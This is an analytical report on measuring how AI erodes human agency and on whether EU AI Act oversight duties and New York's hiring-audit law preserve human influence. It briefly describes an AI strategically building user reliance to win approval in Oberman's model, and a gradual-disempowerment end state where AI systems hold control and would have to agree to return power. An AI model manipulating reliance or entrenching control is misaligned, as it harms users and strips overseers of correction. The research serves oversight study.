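The time reviewers spend on each case is easy to record. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says review becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time, but it sets no ideal figure because cases differ. It cites research on moderators at a social network who typically had a few seconds for each post. An officer who closes a forty-page file after ten seconds has not read it, but keeping it open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the officer read it.

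Both the Dutch authority and EDPS also recommend giving reviewers some cases to decide without the software. This measure bears most directly on whether people could take decisions back. In a talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a researcher from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team proposed measuring how far people's skills decay as they use AI and how far institutions become locked in to particular tools. Even if ten officers can each decide a claim unaided, their agency may not be able to handle 10,000 claims that way. It would also need enough staff and a working manual procedure, which it could test by running one office without the software for a week.

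### Counting people in decisive coalitions

The measures above concern one reviewer at a time. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study groups using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

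When a panel of three people decides benefit appeals by majority, any two members can decide the outcome, so each of the three possible pairs is a minimal decisive coalition. If an AI system replaces one person, only one pair is all human, though every pair still includes a person. If AI systems replace two people, they can outvote the one who remains. The minimal coalition has two members in every case, so its size alone would not show the change.

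Moon and Boudreaux think AI erodes human agency in three ways: people lose decision-making roles, AI systems gain them, and AI controls the agenda by shaping which options people see. Replacing the panel's members combines the first two. The third could happen with an entirely human panel if software decided which appeals reached it. The model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could in principle consist of people, so an evaluator also has to check who belongs to it. In the interview, Boudreaux describes an end state with AI systems in control, from which people might not recover because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

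Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, and that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The test adds information that counting coalition members can't, because a count based on the voting rules records only formal authority. For example, if no refusal of a claim takes effect without an officer's signature, every coalition that can refuse a claim includes a person, even if she signs whatever the software recommends.

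### An index for people who take AI advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from the officer's actual behaviour. The influence coefficient, ε, is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. It changes with use:

ε next round = (1 − δ) × ε now + η × (1 − ε now)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.10 for η and 0.05 for δ, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round and 18.5% after two. The rate eventually settles at about 67%.

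Oberman defines a person's power as the best result she can guarantee by her own choices, whatever the AI advises. Under his assumptions, which include that the AI could recommend anything she might have done anyway, this guarantee never rises and may fall as ε grows. The disempowerment index compares two values:

disempowerment = value she could have attained alone − expected value of how things now continue

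He judges both values by the goals she had at the start. In his worked example, the AI earns approval in each round. Its best strategy is to build no reliance in a fifteen-round session but to build it in a sixteen-round session. Checking a system's influence only at launch could therefore miss what happens in longer use.

The index combines influence with welfare, so an AI that made every decision for someone could produce a low or even negative score if it chose well by her original goals. An evaluator would need to report ε and the guaranteed result separately. Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want, and people who use advice to form their own plans. He always compares people with their initial selves, although their ability to manage alone may decline. His results are mathematical, and he has not yet estimated ε for real users.

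### Empowerment as a link between actions and later states

A third family of measures comes from robotics and machine learning, where empowerment means the strength of the connection between what someone does and what happens later. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write it as

E = I(actions; later state | starting state)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. If an officer approves half of her claims and refuses half, and each decision stands, her empowerment is one bit. If a manager always restores the software's recommendation, it is zero. Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as the drop in a bystander's empowerment compared with what it would be under a reference AI assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grids where an assistant moved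 boxes to help one user, they found such a drop for a second, equally simulated person in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the conditions.

The two reviewers show a difficulty with using this measure in an office. If the starting state includes only the software's recommendation, A and B both score 0.47 bits, because each reverses 10% of decisions and every reversal stands. If the starting state also includes whether the recommendation was wrong, B's score stays at 0.47 but A's falls to 0.21, because A's actions follow the facts and are easier to predict, and the formula scores varied behaviour higher. An older version of empowerment uses the most information a person's actions could carry. It would give both reviewers one bit, but also an officer who can reverse decisions and never does.

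*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures power by people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, allowing for their beliefs, social norms and limited rationality. This measure deals better with an example from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Her actions have enormous effects, but she cannot use them to get what she wants. *A Fair Objective* does not examine people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of what happens in a legislature or a ministry.

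### What has been tried on real institutions

Seeded-error tests have the longest record, because airports have used them routinely for years and researchers have checked the results against covert tests. Random withholding of advice has been tried in at least one working court. Override rates are easy to collect wherever reviewers' actions are logged, but the regulators who recommend them offer no evidence that the rates track influence. Sharma and colleagues studied individuals rather than institutions. They found that the potential for disempowerment rose over time in data from user feedback, but could not establish why. The RAND model, Oberman's index and the empowerment measures remain theory or simulation, and RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply its model to new AI systems.

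At least one project aims to track the loss across society as a whole. The summary of Rob Wiblin's August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists several emerging projects, including a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much agency people are losing over time. No such index appears to have been published yet.

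## Do duties of human oversight preserve human influence?

The measures above can show whether a reviewer has influence, but not whether a law gave her that influence. Nobody can yet observe whether the best-known oversight duty, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, does so, because it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An evaluator can still split the duty into steps and compare each step with studies of people who work with AI advice. In several of those studies, people kept real influence over decisions but often failed to use it to correct the AI's mistakes.

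### What the law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the provider, which develops a high-risk system, responsible for making oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the Act treats human influence as a means of protection. An evaluator has to ask both whether overseers can change decisions and whether their changes protect anyone.

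The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and eight months later for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation's recitals say the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

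The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies if it is built to a published harmonised standard. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for what makes oversight "effective".

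A provider that has put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, including the human oversight duty, unless the design changes significantly.

### The steps between the duty and its result

The Act contains no explicit theory of change, but we can reconstruct one from its text and from research on what overseers need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, so she can actually change the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, so she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. She has self-control, which she may lose if the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. And she has fitting intentions, which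 means she wants to reduce the risk.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn these conditions into practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether signs of a problem are available to the overseer, and whether she detects them and interprets them correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she can act and whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment.

| Step | What must hold | What the Act provides |
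|---|---|---|
| Someone takes on the job | The organisation gives the role to a particular person, who knows it is hers | Deployers must assign competent, trained people with authority and support |
| She has time and information | The signs of a problem reach her early enough to act on | Providers must enable her to understand the system's limits and monitor it. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case |
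| She notices errors | She detects the signs, interprets them correctly and stays attentive | Providers must enable her to interpret the output and stay aware of over-reliance |
| She can intervene and wants to | An effective action is open to her, and she has reason to take it | She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. The Act hardly addresses her motives |
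| Her intervention counts | The decision changes, and the change makes harm less likely or less severe | This is the purpose of the duty, which the Act states but does not require anyone to measure |

Motives are the largest gap, as Sterz and colleagues note. A reviewer who can reverse a decision may have good reasons not to. Like the Polish employment advisers, she may have to explain every override. A manager whose job is to hire the best candidates may resist correcting unfair selection if that means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they process.

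The steps also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt rather than how well they performed, but it suggests that taking away an overseer's options can affect the rest of her work.

The four conditions are hard to test as they stand. Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. If she misses an error, someone can always defend the theory by saying she did not know enough. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how much training, information and time will count as enough.

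### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination when the AI giving advice is biased.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job, and then played a game that stood in for a loan. In it, they received 100 units of experimental currency, invested them to get 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and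 nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose between these applicants. In the three arms, 460 people decided alone, 474 received advice from a fair AI, and 477 received advice from a generic one. Each person picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, showed them the AI's grade for each characteristic, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Few real overseers get such clear information about a system's bias.

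Participants gave the AI's advice little weight. When the AI graded the first applicant two points above the second, participants chose the first about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

Even this weak influence changed who was successful. People who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Advice from the fair AI removed the advantage for women but not the one for Germans. People advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and also favoured Germans over Italians.

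The overseers had nevertheless kept their influence. Before seeing any applicants, they had stated which characteristics they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices equally strongly in all three arms. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how this can happen:

chance of choosing a woman over a man = a + b × preference for women

Here b measures how far a participant's own preference affects her choice, and a reflects everything that shifts participants' choices in general. The generic AI lowered a but left b much the same, so each person's preference mattered about as much as before, but from a starting point that the AI had moved for everyone. An evaluator who measured only whether reviewers' judgements changed decisions would have concluded that oversight was working and missed the discrimination.

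Some overseers also departed from the fair AI's advice so that they could favour the applicants they preferred. A duty that preserved more of their influence would have let more of their bias affect the decisions.

The thirteen participants in follow-up interviews and workshops saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their past decisions had been right. The Commission's summary of the project, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

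The experiment was a simulation in which each applicant was described by six characteristics and a grade. Participants had no manager, backlog or prospect of an appeal, and nobody had trained them as overseers. The models were random forests, an older technique, and turned a few columns of data into a yes or no. A current system that writes a fluent assessment of each applicant might persuade people more, or might give them more to check.

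The experiment also had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it measures how AI advice changes people's decisions, but not how much people improve on an AI's decisions. The generic AI strongly favoured men and participants followed it only weakly, so their oversight probably reduced its bias without removing it.

### Where people deferred more, and where they helped

Other studies have found much stronger deference. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people followed a racially biased AI's preferences among candidates up to 90% of the time, although without AI they selected from each group at equal rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less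 accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

The clearest recent case of people improving on an AI comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters look for suitable people in a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023 software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they may check or skip before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They calculated a parity ratio:

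parity ratio = share of available women contacted / share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men have the same chance of hearing about a job.

| How candidates reached the shortlist | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, after skipping the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |

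The recruiters chose which recommendations to check partly by how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect different kinds of job. A safer comparison uses only the 37,070 vacancies where they checked the list. The AI's top candidates for those vacancies would have given a ratio of 0.710. The ratio was 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list and 0.876 for those they then found in their own searches. All three figures cover the same jobs, so differences in difficulty between vacancies cannot explain the improvement.

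It is less clear how the recruiters achieved this. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, but that would be difficult because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender. The ratio also counts everyone with an available CV, qualified or not, so it measures balance and not the quality of the match.

Jobindex recruiters also did more than approve or reject the AI's suggestions, because they could search the whole database themselves. The result is therefore better evidence for giving people their own means of reaching a decision than for requiring their approval at the end. Sterz and colleagues discuss a related proposal, that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's, to avoid anchoring on it. At Jobindex, people saw the AI's list first and still made their most balanced selections afterwards. Only a trial that randomized the order could show which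 order works better.

### Can better design answer the critics?

Ben Green's 2022 critique covered 41 policy documents from around the world. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports Green's conclusion that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies require. They rely on algorithms too much in some situations and too little in others, and are bad at judging whether a particular prediction is accurate. An oversight rule can therefore create a false sense of security and help to legitimise a flawed system. The arrangement is also odd, because organisations tend to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff and then ask people to catch its mistakes.

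In the benefits example, review could add more errors than it removed. If e is the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's hit rate and f her false-alarm rate, review reduces the total number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e), or h / f > (1 − e) / e

If both kinds of error matter equally, a reviewer of an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases improves the results only if her hit rate (the share of the AI's errors she catches) is more than 9 times her false-alarm rate (the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses). If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, her hit rate must be more than 99 times as high. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would then do more harm than good if she wrongly reversed just over 0.4% of correct decisions. Under the same assumption, as AI systems improve, reviewers whose skill stays the same will eventually make the results worse.

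Green proposed requiring government agencies to justify in writing why they want to use an algorithm, and to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works. If no such evidence exists, they would have to run experiments.

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and argues for institutions that expect them to fail. He distinguishes a lack of competence from bad incentives, which need different remedies, and adapts six principles from democratic theory:

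- Institutions should justify their use of AI and show that their overseers are competent.
- Auditors should rotate, so that they do not depend on one client for repeat business.
- Several people should share important decisions.
- Institutions should limit and check one another's powers.
- People affected by a decision should be able to appeal, and negligent overseers might face liability.
- Organisations should publish how their oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

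The principles address motives far more directly than Article 14 does. An officer who expects an appeal has a reason to read the file even if her manager prefers speed. But Laux derives the principles from political theory and has not tested them on AI oversight, and he acknowledges that they can conflict. For example, rotating auditors out after a year means losing their experience.

Whether a second reviewer improves oversight depends on how carefully each reviewer checks. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch 40% of false matches and miss 60%. If two reviewers work independently and either can block a match, 36% of false matches get past both (0.6 × 0.6). But if each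 relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and catches 20%, then 64% get through (0.8 × 0.8), more than with one careful reviewer. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Critics of oversight also disagree about how much the existing studies prove. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, writes that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in system performance, yet he criticises researchers for generalising from highly stylised experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly finds that most research consists of conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial tasks. This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a human check always helps, but it does little to show whether a trained reviewer with a manageable caseload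 would help in a particular office. Green's demand for local evidence is therefore more persuasive than a general verdict for or against oversight.

### Checklists and tests

Regulators will have to decide what evidence of compliance to accept. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe options ranging from checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had training and has been told about her tendency to trust the AI too much. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

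A checklist takes little effort and can reveal an implementation failure, such as a missing stop button, but not a theory failure. A test can reveal both, but it requires people with expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. Its results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the software or staff change. Testers may also disagree about what counts as an error, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

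Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by testing when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money but miss organisations that complete every item and still have ineffective oversight. A regulator could instead test a random sample of deployers, whatever their checklists show. Laux thought that reading a duty to run such tests into the draft Act would go too far, but he wanted the technical standards to require disclosure of how well overseers perform. Most of the standards are still unwritten, so the standards bodies could still include this requirement.

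### How well the evidence supports each step

| Step | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes on the job | Untested | The duty does not apply yet, and the studies began with people already in the role |
| She has time and information | Untested | Nobody knows what deployers will provide. In the hiring and lending experiment, clear information about bias was not enough |
| She notices errors | Contradicted as a general assumption | People anchored on risk scores, and dermatologists followed wrong answers |
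| She can intervene | Supported where she makes the final choice | Professionals in the experiment and Jobindex recruiters often departed from the AI's advice |
| She wants to intervene | Contradicted, on limited evidence | Participants followed an AI they knew to be discriminatory as often as a fair one, and interviewees put their employer first |
| Her intervention changes the final decision | Untested in organisations with several layers | In both studies nobody else could restore the AI's choice |
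| The change reduces harm | Contradicted in the experiment, supported at Jobindex | The generic AI still produced discrimination, while recruiters made the AI's shortlists more balanced |

The steps with the best evidence concern reviewers' power over decisions, which Article 14 of the AI Act also specifies most concretely. The Act could therefore give reviewers real influence over individual decisions and still do little for the people whose rights it is meant to protect.

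### What to measure before December 2027

As of December 2026, researchers have about a year to collect baseline data on the Annex III uses. They could start with Gaube and colleagues' template, which records who oversees a system, what information and authority they have, and how they should respond to problems. If deployers completed it now and again in 2029, an evaluator could see which arrangements had changed. She would need to record staff training separately, because the amending regulation weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures that support their learning.

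Deployers should also save the AI's recommendation before a person sees it, and then the final decision. Evaluators could then estimate what the AI would have decided alone, as Kaya and Bogers did, without letting it decide anything. Deployers would also need to keep old versions of the software so that evaluators can rerun them.

Hit rates take longer to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many known errors in each period:

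n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 40% to 50%, n is about 384. An agency that planted ten errors a week would need 38 weeks, so it would have to begin by early March 2027. It would need more time if a few officers handled most of the cases, because results from the same officer tend to be similar.

Comparing outcomes between groups requires personal data that many organisations do not hold. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names, a method that would not work for disability. Deployers now also have a legal basis in European Union law for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

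The exemption for older systems may provide a comparison group. An evaluator could compare oversight of hiring systems launched shortly before 2 December 2027 with oversight of similar systems launched shortly after. The comparison would fail if providers rushed their weakest systems to market before the deadline, so the evaluator should start recording launch dates and error rates well before then.

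## Do disclosure rules give people more influence?

Disclosure rules are meant to help people outside an organisation, whereas oversight duties give a say to a reviewer inside it. Job applicants, for example, can't reverse a decision, but they can apply elsewhere, complain or sue. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software, is the AI disclosure rule that researchers have studied most closely at each step. They have found little sign that it gives applicants more influence, though a few employers seem to have returned screening to human recruiters, mainly to avoid the law's requirements.

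### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil describe an "action cycle" through which publishing information can change behaviour. An organisation publishes information, and people find it, understand it and act on it, for instance by buying from someone else. The organisation then has to notice why people are behaving differently and decide to improve. An employer that receives fewer applications after publishing a poor audit may blame the salary it offered, which would stop the cycle.

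Disclosure worked with American water suppliers. Since the late 1990s, they have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants in their water, and larger suppliers have had to mail it. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts, Bennear and Olmstead estimated that among suppliers required to mail their reports, the rule cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most households cannot switch water suppliers, so the suppliers were probably responding to complaints, or the fear of them, rather than to lost customers.

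In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. It hoped to strengthen competition, but average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They concluded that publication had made it easier for suppliers to avoid competing on price. Although people found, understood and used the information, sellers made the best use of it.

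### What New York expected to happen

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reconstructs the theory of change behind Local Law 144. In this theory, applicants learn that an employer uses a hiring tool and see how it treats different groups, so they can decide whether to apply. Employers and software vendors, worried about losing applicants or facing a federal discrimination case, adopt fairer tools or stop using hiring tools.

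The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The city rules that accompany the text of New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) include an example in which 48% of men and 47% of women pass a screening tool, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is about 0.98. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and a tool with a lower ratio can still be legal.

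An employer has to comply only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law no longer applies, although the score still counts almost as much as each of the other criteria.

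The test therefore rewards employers for giving human judgement more weight, at least on paper. It also means two employers can use the same software but only one has to publish an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it does not cover tools for finding people who have not yet applied. A system like the one at Jobindex would be exempt.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

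In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a keen applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

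The 18 out of 391 employers (5%) can't be read as a compliance rate, because an employer may post nothing for many reasons. It may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it has hidden on an obscure page or decided not to publish, or it may send its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

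The true rate is

compliance rate = covered employers that posted an audit / all covered employers

The compliance rate is the number of covered employers that posted audits divided by the number of employers the law covered. If the law covered all 18 employers that posted audits and the students missed none, the first number is 18. The second could be anything from 18 to 391, so the compliance rate could be anything from 5% to 100%. Even the 18 is doubtful, because one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

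Null compliance prevents us from judging the theory as a whole, because the website of an employer that posted nothing looks the same whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. If most of these employers are breaking the law, this is an implementation failure and the theory remains largely untested. If most are exempt, employers have carried out the law as written and applicants still learn almost nothing about the software that screens them, which would be a theory failure.

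Some employers are almost certainly breaking the law. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold an audit, because a low impact ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a fine deters only employers who expect the city to impose it.

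### Waiting for complaints

The department has mostly relied on complaints to find violations. In its guidance, it asks people to include the tool's name and type in a complaint, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know either.

The New York State Comptroller examined this system from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the law requires and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

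The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but it provides no evidence about employers that had published none.

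The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would probably have seen little even if non-compliance were widespread. Suppose the chance of receiving few complaints is 0.99 if violations are rare and 0.95 if they are common, because few applicants would know about the violations and most calls don't reach the right place. Someone who began 50% confident that violations were common should still be 49% confident after learning that few people had complained.

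Lack of resources explains part of this. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department she then led had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. Limited legal powers may also explain it, but this is more disputed. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department has this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much more actively without amending it.

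The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. The department may reverse that decision. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

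### Could an applicant use an audit?

An evaluator can still test the later links by looking only at employers that published something. The rules require them to post the audit clearly and conspicuously in the employment section of their website, but some put it in a page footer, a drop-down menu or a list of frequently asked questions. The students often failed to find anything within 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits. Since many employers had probably posted nothing, these averages partly reflect searches for documents that did not exist.

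The students also struggled to recognise audits, and only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audits actually were audits. Large employers publish privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits that look much like the audits the students were trying to find. Wright and colleagues had told the students to include anything plausible, which explains some of the errors, but ordinary applicants would not have the students' training.

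Understanding the audit is harder still. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers do not have to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. The researchers based their judgment on reading the reports and did not test real applicants, but it is hard to see how someone could interpret a table of impact ratios without being told what they are.

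Applicants who do understand the figures have few ways to act on them. The notice must let them request another selection process, which DLA Piper calls a right to "opt out", but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. Applicants also don't know how biased the human alternative would be. They can refuse to apply, but this hurts a person who needs work far more than it hurts an employer with thousands of applicants. They may not get a timely warning, because the employer can post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job.

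### What the audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or positions. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later sample and counted audits instead of ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. We also can't infer much about hiring tools in general from the low share of poor ratios, since employers with bad results have the most reason to keep them private.

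In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several audits more applicants lacked this information than had it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

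Suppose the tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women and half of the men, so the reported impact ratio is 0.8. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% (40 of 120) to 50% (60 of 120), and the true ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance, though neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

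The audits can also measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, the rules define success as scoring above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio based on interviews is 0.33, but the audit would not reveal this.

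Auditors may pool data from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Where there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. In some audits the test scores came from a random-number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. Most of these practices are legal, so stricter enforcement would produce more audits with the same defects.

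Other omissions do break the rules. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits. They also found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the annual audit requirement or stopped using the tool.

### Did employers change anything?

Some employers probably did stop using AI hiring tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it does not use hiring tools for jobs based in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, a lawyer said some people had told him they were giving up AI tools they had used. This evidence is only a company's account of itself and a lawyer's account of conversations, and neither shows how common the response is.

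Employers that gave up their tools did so to avoid the work of auditing and the legal risk of publishing, not because applicants had read an audit and gone elsewhere. Their decision gives human recruiters more influence over who gets an interview, but applicants have no more than before. It may not make hiring fairer either. Some of the lawyer's clients worried that without AI they would reach fewer candidates from varied backgrounds, and in the European hiring and lending experiment, people who chose without AI also discriminated.

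Null compliance also hides this response. An employer that stopped using its tool because of the law posts no audit, and neither does one that kept using the tool and ignored the law. Counting published audits would therefore treat abandoning a tool, one of the law's clearest effects, as possible non-compliance.

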